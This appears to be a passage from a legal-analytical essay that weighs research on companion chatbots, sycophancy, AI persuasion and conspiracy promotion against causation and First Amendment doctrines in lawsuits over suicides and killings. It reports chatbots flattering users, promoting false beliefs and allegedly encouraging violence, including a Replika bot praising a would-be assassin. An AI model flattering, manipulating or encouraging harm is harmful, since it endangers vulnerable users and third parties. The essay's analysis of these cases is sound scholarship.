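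Participants gave weekly ratings from 0 to 100. Those with the warm versions were 6 points sadder than those with the cold ones when the week's conversations ended, and felt 10 points better understood. At the end of the month they were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. These effects on attachment peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and then fell, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models for the same trait, and the median model released in 2025 scored about +0.28. A plaintiff therefore can't assume that a warmer chatbot is a worse one, but being milder than the most extreme version tested is no defence for a company whose chatbot is moderately warm.

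Wellbeing did not change along with attachment. On a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the warm and cold versions differed by 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. The warm versions improved people's mood just after a conversation, but the improvement shrank over the month. One randomised comparison favoured plaintiffs, since people who discussed emotional matters ended up 0.06 standard deviations worse off than people who discussed politics. When the researchers compared both groups with people in a separate study who had used the chatbot only once, the politics group appeared to have improved and the emotional group to have stayed the same. This comparison is weaker because the researchers had not randomised people between the two studies, but it suggests that the emotional group missed a benefit rather than suffered an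 injury.

Kirk and colleagues regard growing sadder at each parting while liking the chatbot less as a signal of dependency. They report a "number needed to harm" of 23, meaning that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more showed this pattern. Together with their odds ratio, this implies that the share rose from roughly 21% to 25%, a relative risk of about 1.2. For warm versions and emotional topics combined, the number was 11, which implies a rise from about 18% to 27% and a relative risk of 1.5. Both are below the relative risk of 2 that some courts look for. The pattern also isn't a diagnosis, and it would fit someone who was bored with the study but a little sorry to see it end.

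Memory had almost no effect. This weakens Tess's case, because her lawyers would probably list Pally's stored memories among its dangerous features. However, a month of short chats may be too little for memory to matter.

These trials separate design from content better than the social media research does. Kara Bagot couldn't name a study that held the posts constant and varied the features, whereas Kirk and colleagues kept the model and the menus of topics the same and varied the model's manner. But in the researchers' tests, over a slightly wider range of settings, sycophancy rose from 37% to 89% as warmth increased, so a defendant can ask which of the two caused the attachment. And because a chatbot expresses warmth in words, its maker can still argue that the trait is protected content.

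### Flattery

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on sycophancy with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people each recalled a real quarrel and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those who got the endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Participants also wrote letters to the other person, and half of those in the sycophantic condition contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 75% in the other condition. The letters are better evidence than the ratings because writing an apology is a behaviour, although the analysis of them was exploratory.

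Experiments without a neutral chatbot can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them humbler. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in a three-week trial of 1,364 American adults, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas. About 16% of the chatbot users failed to finish, compared with 10% of the people without one.

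The sycophantic group rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, and the neutral group at 5.70, an effect size (*d*) of 0.20. The sycophantic group also became a little more inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot rather than to friends and family. But they spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and their general mood was no worse. The effect on satisfaction is real but small, and no court would award damages for that outcome.

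Whether a neutral chatbot is the right comparison depends on what Tess alleges. If she claims that Pally's maker carelessly built it to flatter her, a court applying the but-for test would ask what would have happened with a Pally that didn't flatter, and a trial of sycophantic against neutral chatbots suits that question well. If she claims that the company should have warned her parents, who would then have kept her off the app, she needs a comparison with no chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues had such a group, but its members answered only the first and last surveys, while the researchers tracked social satisfaction weekly. The trial therefore shows that flattery lowered satisfaction relative to neutral replies, but not that a flattering chatbot left people less satisfied than having no chatbot.

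### Trials that found benefits

Defendants will bring randomised evidence of their own, mostly from chatbots built for therapy. Researchers at Dartmouth College tested one, Therabot, in a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives an average fall of 51% in symptoms of depression and 31% in anxiety, measured against users' own earlier scores. People on the waiting list also became less depressed in the first four weeks, by a little under half as much as Therabot users, so only part of the 51% fall is due to Therabot, though that part is still a large benefit.

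A bigger trial in Israel, by Anat Shoshani and colleagues, randomly assigned 995 university students to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, to group therapy or to a waiting list. The students had mild to moderate distress, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports that anxiety scores in the Kai group ended up 2.17 points lower than in the therapy group and 2.15 points lower than on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore did no more for anxiety than waiting did, which makes Kai's advantage over it less impressive. The trial's abstract, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), also links improvement to how strong a bond students felt with the chatbot. The trial did not randomise the bond,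 so students may have felt closer to Kai because they were getting better.

Some of this research has commercial ties. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a wellbeing app called Flourish. Two of the six authors are employees and board members of the company that makes the app, and a third holds shares in it. The abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *An RCT on AI and mental health* (2025), describes a six-week trial of 486 undergraduates with a waiting-list control group. A judge wouldn't exclude an expert for citing the trial, but a jury would hear that one of its authors holds shares in the company.

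There is less evidence that companion chatbots help. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to one temporarily relieved loneliness, more than watching YouTube and about as much as talking to a stranger. In another experiment, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer worked better than texting with a companion chatbot, though the human pairs had briefly met in person first.

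The therapy trials help Pally's maker only a little, because Pally doesn't deliver a course of treatment and nobody supervises it. According to a release on EurekAlert!, Kai had a human support team available around the clock, and the system alerted the team to signs of acute distress. Michael Heinz, who led the Therabot trial, said that no generative AI agent was ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health, and Tess's lawyers could read that remark to the jury.

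A randomised trial in which a chatbot reduced clinical depression also makes it harder for a company to argue that text on a screen is too weak to affect the condition. If one chatbot can improve depression scores within weeks, it is more plausible that a different one could worsen them. This satisfies only Hill's plausibility factor, because many treatments that help have no similar version that harms.

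### The missing minors

Every large trial of companionship or sycophancy described here recruited adults, but RAND's *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* reports that 19.2% of American adolescents and young adults in a 2025 survey had used chatbots for mental health advice.

The experiments that involve minors are of little use to a court. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents read and rated two chatbot conversations, one friendlier than the other, in random order, but did not talk to a chatbot as part of the study. The review *Artificial intelligence and immersive technologies for LGBTQ+ youth* describes a one-week test of a support chatbot with 20 people aged 14 to 19, which found no significant change in depression or isolation. *Effects of low-intensity secondary theory-based Chatbot intervention for adolescents with digital addictions* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026)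 sets out plans for a proper randomised trial with adolescents, but its chatbot is meant to treat addiction to games and social media. An ethics board can approve such a trial because it aims to help teenagers.

Even with adults, researchers avoid the kinds of conversations that families describe in their lawsuits. In an earlier version of the sycophancy paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explained that they chose fairly low-stakes quarrels to limit participants' distress.

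An expert can reply that courts don't require trials that would be unethical to run, and that under *Garner* she can reason from related evidence if she explains the connection. She would need a good explanation. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) treats it as a reasonable hypothesis that teenagers are more sensitive than adults to a chatbot that seems to care about them, but warns that adult findings don't automatically carry over. A defence lawyer would certainly mention that in the ChatGPT trial, older adults were slightly more likely than younger ones to become dependent. The adult trials support a mechanism that might operate in a sixteen-year-old girl, but the expert would need other evidence that it does.

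### Short trials, soft outcomes, old models

The participants used their chatbots far less than Tess uses Pally. In the ChatGPT trial, people averaged 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the month. Tess spends longer than that with Pally in a single night. Her total over seven months is about 630 hours, some 250 times the average participant's total for the trial.

The trials can't support strong claims by either side. A company can't use them to show that three hours a night is safe, because nobody in them used a chatbot for nearly that long. The heaviest user in the ChatGPT trial averaged 28 minutes a day. Nor can a plaintiff estimate the harm from longer use by multiplying a small effect by 250. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness at parting grew over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. Meanwhile, the warm versions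 lost more than half of their initial advantage in how engaging people found them. The first trend suggests that seven months would be much worse than one, while the second suggests that people lose interest.

The objection about outcomes is the hardest to answer. The measures that changed (attachment, stubbornness, satisfaction with friends) are not illnesses, and the measures closest to illness hardly changed. California's evidence, which measured blasts of noise, had the same weakness. Most of the measures are also self-reported. Kirk and colleagues tested behaviour by giving people the chance to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% did so, but people with warm versions were not significantly more likely to do so than people with cold ones.

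Tess's expert could argue that attachment is a step towards depression, because a girl who relies on Pally may see less of her friends. She would then need evidence for the later steps, but the flattered adults did not see less of other people. A state defending a content-neutral law is better placed, because its legislature could treat dependence on a chatbot as a harm in itself. The state could then cite a randomised trial showing that design can increase attachment, though the trial tested only adults.

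Trials of older model versions can still be relevant in court, because lawsuits concern past events. Fang and Ibrahim's teams used versions of GPT-4o and Kirk's used Llama 3.1, which their makers have since replaced. *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns GPT-4o, so a trial of a newer model would fit that case less well. For other products, an expert can treat the chatbot's behaviour, rather than its version number, as the exposure. If she ran the same test prompts on Pally 3 and it scored near +0.5 for relationship-seeking, she could argue that the curve for attachment applies to it. The defence would point out that another AI model did the scoring, and that real apps differ from a laboratory chatbot in many other ways, such as sending messages to users who stay away.

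### What an average can hide

A trial can find no average effect on wellbeing even if the chatbot seriously harms a few people. Suppose that a warm chatbot lowers the wellbeing of 2% of its users by one standard deviation and does not affect the rest. On an app with a million users, that would be 20,000 people, but the average would fall by only 0.02 standard deviations, well inside the interval that Kirk and colleagues reported. The interval does rule out some more widespread harm. If a tenth of users had become that much worse and nobody had improved, the average would have fallen by 0.10 standard deviations, and the trial would very probably have detected it.

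To argue that Tess belongs to a vulnerable minority, her expert has to show that one exists. In the ChatGPT trial, people with a stronger tendency to become attached to others ended the month lonelier, and people who had already used companion chatbots ended it more dependent. These findings don't show that ChatGPT was the cause, because everyone in the trial had a chatbot. People who attach easily might have been lonelier that month anyway, and only a comparison with similar people who had no chatbot, or a different one, could show that ChatGPT made the difference. The researchers also tested many traits and described these analyses as exploratory, so an expert who based her opinion on one of them would repeat the mistake that led the court to exclude the expert's testimony in *Onglyza*.

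Ibrahim and colleagues rightly tested whether flattery affected some people more than others, and found no greater effect on people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or more trust in AI. Cheng and colleagues likewise concluded that almost anyone can be susceptible. A defendant could cite both papers as evidence that there is no vulnerable minority. But these traits from Ibrahim and colleagues' study do not include a history of depression or anxiety, and a trial needs many more people to detect a difference between subgroups than to detect an average effect.

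The therapy trials did recruit people with symptoms like Tess's, and on average those people improved, as Pally's maker would surely point out. Tess's lawyers could cite the researchers' own warning, repeated in Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), that without clinicians' oversight such chatbots can become dangerous to users in a crisis. No trial has tested that warning by running a chatbot without this oversight.

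## Experiments on persuasion, and the gap to radicalisation

The trials of chatbots and wellbeing found little effect on anything close to illness. Trials of persuasion have found much larger effects in many more people, and they are the best causal evidence available about chatbots. They are relevant to a growing number of lawsuits alleging that a chatbot helped a user to kill, but they measured only opinions and small actions.

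### How far a chatbot moves opinions

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models for an average of nine minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers randomised whether the model tried to persuade people and which of eight strategies it used. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 11.8 points further than the control condition did. A month after the first experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

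Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to supply facts and evidence. This produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. But many of the models' factual claims were wrong, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Opinions about well-known politicians moved less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a trial by Hause Lin and colleagues that randomly assigned more than 2,300 Americans to a chatbot arguing for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect lasted a month. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot.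 When the researchers ran the same kind of experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs, opinions shifted by more than 10 points. Chatbots seem to move people most on questions they have thought little about. Most people have firmer views on murder than on Trump, so a chatbot would probably shift their views on murder less.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The chatbots beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points. Five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable.

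These experiments tested only short conversations, so neither side in a lawsuit can cite a trial of persuasion repeated over months. A defendant would argue that the effect of one conversation mostly fades, and a plaintiff would reply that the people in these lawsuits talked to a chatbot day after day. Nature Asia (2025) also pointed out that participants in Lin's trial knew the AI would try to persuade them. A lonely user of a companion app may not suspect this.

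### Conspiracy theories, for and against

Belief in conspiracy theories is closer to extremism than an opinion about a ballot measure is. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that a conversation with a chatbot reduced people's existing belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and that the reduction lasted at least two months.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. In the first of four experiments, which used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against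 it. The ordinary GPT-4o raised belief almost as much, by 11.9 points.

Nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted, because the researchers corrected them immediately, as an ethics board would require. In the first experiment, the correction left people believing the theory less than they had at the start, but outside an experiment a user may never hear a correction.

The differences between models would help a plaintiff most. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points, but GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Instructing GPT-4o to use accurate arguments cut its effect to 4.6 points. In many states, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design has to show that a safer one was feasible, and these results are good evidence that a company can build a model that won't persuade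 people of falsehoods.

These experiments also fit the lawsuits less well because the researchers told the models to promote a theory to undecided people, whereas several families allege that a chatbot went along with someone who already had delusions. The sycophancy trials come closer to that situation, but they dealt with quarrels between ordinary people.

### Why a changed opinion is not an injury

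Suppose Pally's maker used the chatbot to campaign for a candidate, and a perfect trial proved that this moved a million users three points toward that candidate. None of them could win damages, because the law of negligence and defective products compensates people for harm such as illness, physical injury and damaged property, not for a changed opinion.

Money is different because someone who hands it over after being lied to may have a claim for fraud. In their last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues let participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A chatbot raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence. A swindler could presumably use a chatbot to persuade people in the same way, and the victims would have a financial loss that a court could measure.

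The First Amendment is the other obstacle, assuming that it covers what a chatbot writes. It protects political argument most strongly, and a state can't restrict such argument for being persuasive. In the experiment with debaters, when the researchers limited a chatbot to human speed and human-length messages, it did no better than debaters they had coached. A state could try to impose the same limits, which look content-neutral because they apply regardless of viewpoint. But if the state's reason was that chatbots argue too well, a judge would probably see the limits as an attempt to suppress persuasion.

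Random assignment to a chatbot also doesn't, on its own, establish the effect of any particular message. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine a therapist and an internet troll randomly assigned to the same rude chatbot. The therapist calms it down, the troll trades insults with it, and their conversations end up very different because of who they are. The experiment can show the effect of being assigned to that chatbot, but isolating the effect of the insults requires further assumptions.

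If a plaintiff blames the way a company trained or instructed its chatbot, a trial that randomises the training or instructions addresses her claim directly. Such a trial cannot show a jury what effect a single sentence had. Framing the case around training or instructions also gives the company less room to argue that she is suing over speech.

### From belief to violence

Someone who commits political violence has usually come to believe something that seems to justify it, formed an intention, found the means and acted, though not always in that order. There is strong evidence that chatbots can change what people believe, but much less that they influence the other steps.

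Most people who hold an extreme belief don't act on it. In the last conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory and said how likely they were to share it. The three models that raised belief had little effect on participants' willingness to post in favour of the theory. If a stronger belief doesn't reliably lead people to post, it is a weak basis for predicting that they will commit a shooting.

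Chatbots can nevertheless get people to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask British adults to sign real petitions. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, this raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. But the second experiment compared only eight strategies, so the true correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8.

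The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and this result matters more for these lawsuits. It suggests that a chatbot might be more dangerous when it encourages someone already inclined to violence than when it tries to persuade peaceful people to become violent. But signing a petition is legal and takes a minute. A plaintiff's expert who reasoned from petitions to murder would face the objection that defeated the experts in *Joiner*, that the analytical gap between the data and the conclusion was too great.

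Almost no experiments have measured chatbots' effect on intention. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) asked about support for political violence in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, an experiment with 1,042 Americans days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. Their chatbot reduced belief in conspiracies about the killing but did not change support for violence, which averaged about 12, near the bottom of the scale. Support that low had little room to fall. It could have risen, but this chatbot was meant to calm people down, so the result isn't evidence about the effect of a chatbot that encourages violence.

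Researchers can't ethically try to make people want to kill, so some experiment on AI agents instead. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026), agents tried to persuade other agents. Support for violent protest at first fell whether or not the agents were trying to persuade, but after about ten turns persuasion produced a small increase relative to the control. This is weaker evidence about humans than the infant mouse studies in *Joiner*, because the mice, like humans, could develop cancer.

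Capability is easier to study, because researchers can randomly assign people to plan something with or without a chatbot and then grade the plans. Anthropic ran an experiment like this on biological weapons in 2025 and reported that people with its model Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet. Most attackers need much less expertise than a biological weapon requires. Police said that a man who blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had used ChatGPT in his planning, and OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had given him only publicly available information. If that is right, he could probably have found the same information with a search engine, and a but-for claim would fail.

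People who are already extremists also use AI to make propaganda. By late 2023, Tech Against Terrorism had collected about 5,000 pieces of AI-generated material from terrorist and extremist channels. Making propaganda with AI is a different problem from a chatbot radicalising the person who talks to it.

### The killings

The evidence on violent acts themselves consists of individual cases, which can mislead when a product is popular. Suppose that 15,000 people in a country commit murder in a year and that a third of them use chatbots, the same share as among everyone else. Police could then find chat logs for 5,000 murderers, and some of the logs would look terrible, even if chatbots had caused no murders.

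In the best-known case, Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle in England on Christmas Day 2021 with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a chatbot companion he had created on the app Replika. When he told Sarai that he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years, starting in a psychiatric hospital.

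The order of events weakens the case against Replika. Before he joined the app that December, Chail had already applied for jobs that might have brought him close to the royal family. Sarai therefore didn't give him the idea, although it may have strengthened his resolve. The judge didn't have to decide whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot, because he was sentencing Chail and nobody was suing Replika's maker.

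American courts will have to consider that question. By September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over deaths and other harm to consumers, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*. One concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in 2025. The plaintiffs say ChatGPT encouraged him. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects the negligence claims in such cases to depend mainly on causation. Another suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT reinforced a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and wrote her a plan to murder him.

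Two more groups of suits concern mass shootings. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and the widow of one victim has sued, saying ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. A woman he injured has also sued, as DeBois (2026) reports in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*. Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and filed a civil suit in June 2026, according to Rinkerman (2026) in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*. The civil suit accuses the company of deceptive practices, among other things, and the deceptive-practices claim may not require proof of causation.

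The largest group comes from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). Victims, families and witnesses have filed 37 claims in federal court in California. The province has also sued OpenAI for not alerting the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

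The *Wall Street Journal* had reported that OpenAI banned her account in June 2025 after she described gun violence, and that employees discussed calling the police but decided against it. In December 2026 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who had excluded the experts in the baby food litigation, ordered that most of the conversations in the court papers be made public. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, summarises OpenAI's reply. The company says the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively, and that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. It also says that she disliked a newer version and that her use then fell by more than 90%.

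### Incitement and instructions

If a chatbot's words are speech, a plaintiff who blames them for violence must usually show that they fall under an exception to the First Amendment. The obvious exception is incitement, which the Supreme Court defined narrowly in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). The speaker must intend to produce imminent lawless action, and the speech must be likely to produce it.

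Research could help show that a chatbot's encouragement was likely to lead to violence. An experiment can't test whether it leads to murder, but evidence that it makes people much more willing to act would be relevant. Research can't establish that violence was imminent when it happened weeks or months after the conversation. Intent is even harder to prove. The law doesn't attribute intentions to software, so a plaintiff would probably need to show that the company wanted violence, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI wanted its users to commit shootings.

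Instructions are a better basis for a claim than encouragement. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a man followed it to murder three people. The court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect someone who intentionally helps a murderer by giving him detailed instructions. But the publisher had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and a chatbot maker is unlikely to concede the same about its product.

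A chatbot differs from a book in a way that could matter, because a user may tell it that he is planning a murder before it answers, whereas an author can't know which reader is planning one. A human employee who helped the user after hearing his plan would be in serious legal trouble. Courts haven't settled whether a company counts as knowing what users tell its chatbot, and more experiments on persuasion won't resolve that question.

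### Aiding and abetting

The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the killer. Their main obstacle is *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which arose from an Islamic State attack that killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. A victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a federal terrorism law because Islamic State had used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the companies. They knew in general that terrorists used their services but had not consciously taken part in the attack, and their algorithms treated the group's posts like anyone else's.

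Population studies can't overcome this, because even proof that ChatGPT doubled the rate of violence among its users would show only the general knowledge that was insufficient in *Taamneh*. A plaintiff might be able to distinguish her case from *Taamneh* with records showing that employees knew a particular user was planning a particular attack, and that the company kept helping that user. The records reported from Tumbler Ridge are more ambiguous, because descriptions of gun violence are not necessarily a plan, and banning an account does not help its user.

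Plaintiffs sometimes cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which Judge Conway let an aiding and abetting claim proceed. The claim alleged that Google helped Character Technologies commit a wrong, so it is poor support for the idea that a chatbot maker aids its own users' crimes.

The rulings on the Buffalo shooting are the closest courts have come to a decision on online radicalisation. In May 2022 a white supremacist murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. Families and survivors sued Meta, Google, Reddit and other companies, alleging that addictive platforms had shown him racist material until he believed it. A trial judge let the suits proceed in March 2024, but an appeals court dismissed the claims against the platforms in July 2025 by three votes to two.

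The majority held that Section 230 protected the companies if the racist posts were other people's speech. If choosing what to show the shooter made the posts the companies' own speech, the First Amendment protected the companies instead. The dissenters thought the plaintiffs were suing over the design of a product. The majority's conclusion would have applied even if every allegation about the shooter's radicalisation was true, so no evidence about how he became a racist could have changed it. For a chatbot maker, the argument that the content is its own speech would be more useful than the Section 230 argument.

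### Another person's crime

A company that loses on all these defences can still argue that the killer's deliberate crime was an intervening cause that broke the chain of causation, as the Sixth Circuit held in *James v. Meow Media*. That argument usually fails if the company should have foreseen the crime. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

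Better data could affect foreseeability, and it might help either side. The 1,800 refusals in the Tumbler Ridge case support OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT mostly resisted, but a plaintiff can call them 1,800 warnings about one user. A jury would also want to know how unusual that user was, and only the companies know how many people they flag for violent talk and how many of those attack someone. If a company flags 10,000 people a year and two of them attack someone, each flag is a very weak predictor, but if it flags 20 and two attack, ignoring a flag looks reckless.

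A company isn't liable for foreseeable harm if it had no duty to act. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's Supreme Court required psychotherapists to take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient threatens. OpenAI denies that it has a similar duty. Judges decide whether a duty exists as a question of law, partly by weighing the burden it would impose. They could use data on false alarms in that decision, but no amount of data would require them to treat a chatbot company like a therapist.

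If a court recognises a duty, the families' claim about OpenAI's failure to call the police becomes easier to prove than a claim about radicalisation. The families would have to show that the police would probably have stopped Van Rootselaar if OpenAI had called in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, but not that ChatGPT changed what she believed or wanted. To show how the police would have responded, they could use police records and testimony, along with evidence of what officers did after similar reports about other people.

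## Population data, natural experiments and company records

Lawyers on both sides can also use data on what has happened since hundreds of millions of people began using chatbots. These data cover years rather than weeks, and they include people in crisis, whom experiments mostly exclude. But who used a chatbot and for how long was not random, and some of the most alarming figures are almost useless as evidence of causation.

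### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). OpenAI estimated that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of a possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users that month, so the percentages come to roughly 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, some of whom belong to more than one group.

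OpenAI expected the estimates to change as its methods improved, but it does not appear to have published newer ones. The company released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

The company also cautioned that a system sensitive enough to catch most dangerous conversations will flag some harmless ones. When the danger is rare, the false alarms can outnumber the real cases. Suppose that 500 in a million users are planning suicide in a given week, and that the system flags 90% of them and 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 450 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. The total is 0.145% of users, almost exactly OpenAI's estimate, although the true rate in this example is about a third of that. OpenAI's post gives no error rates, so outsiders can't correct for the false alarms.

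Even an accurate count has to be compared with the rate in the general population. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) cites a figure of 12.8 million American adults who seriously considered suicide in 2023, about 5% of all adults. If each did so in only one week of the year, about 0.1% of adults would be considering suicide in any given week. Such thoughts often last much longer, so the real figure must be higher. The 0.15% figure is therefore not obviously high, but it isn't reassuring, because explicit planning is graver than serious thoughts, and many people would not tell a chatbot about either.

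### Why a count is not an effect

The arithmetic applied to murderers' chat logs also applies to suicides. About 14 in 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot has 100 million users with that average risk and has no effect on any of them, 14,000 of its users will still die by suicide each year (100,000,000 × 14/100,000). If half of those 14,000 used it daily, about 7,000 would have talked to it within a day or so of their deaths.

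Now suppose the chatbot raises the risk by 10%. Deaths rise to 15,400, of which the chatbot caused 1,400. Nobody could infer this from the total, because a chatbot's users are not a cross-section of the public. In the survey reported in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026), 61.5% of daily AI users were male. The yearly suicide rate in the United States is roughly 23 per 100,000 for males and 6 for females. The expected rate is therefore 14.5 for a group that is half male and about 16.5 for one that is 61.5% male. Among 100 million users, that difference amounts to about 2,000 deaths a year, more than the chatbot caused in the example. The total would not reveal a benefit either. If the chatbot had prevented 1,000 of the 14,000 deaths, reporters could still find the families of the 13,000 people who died.

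Some defenders of chatbots make the opposite mistake. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, opposes a federal bill to keep minors off companion chatbots on the ground that youth suicide rates have not risen along with chatbot use. This is a fair use of Hill's coherence factor against the claim that chatbots are a major cause of youth suicide, but it is weak evidence against a smaller effect. If half of all teenagers used a product that doubled their risk, the national rate would rise by 50%, which would be obvious. If only 5% used it, the rate would rise by 5%, and an unrelated fall could easily cancel that out.

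### Surveys and cohorts

To measure an effect, researchers have to compare chatbot users with similar people who use chatbots less or not at all. Perlis and colleagues surveyed 20,847 American adults in April and May 2025, and 10.3% of them used AI at least daily. After adjustment for age, sex, income and other characteristics, daily users had 29% higher odds of at least moderate depression. An odds ratio exaggerates the relative risk when an outcome is common, and about a quarter of the less frequent users also had depression at that level, so the relative risk was closer to 1.2. Even if AI caused the whole difference, it would account for only about one in six cases of depression among daily users.

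It may have caused none of them. One possibility is reverse causation, in which depression leads people to use chatbots. Another is confounding. The separation of Tess's parents, for example, could have both made her depressed and left her alone in the evenings with Pally. Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that their results are "equally consistent" with depression leading to AI use. They found the association with personal use of AI but not with use for work or school, which suggests that chatbot use alone does not explain it. But lonely people may well be more likely to use AI for personal reasons.

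The same group then tried to establish the order of events. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used target trial emulation, in which researchers specify a randomised trial and then imitate it as closely as they can with existing data. They compared adults who used AI at least several times a week with those who used it less. At follow-up, the change in depression scores was 0.18 points lower among the frequent users than among the others, on a scale from 0 to 27 (95% confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59). In the 2025 survey, the gap between daily users and non-users was about one point. If AI use caused that whole gap, this study should probably have found a sign of it.

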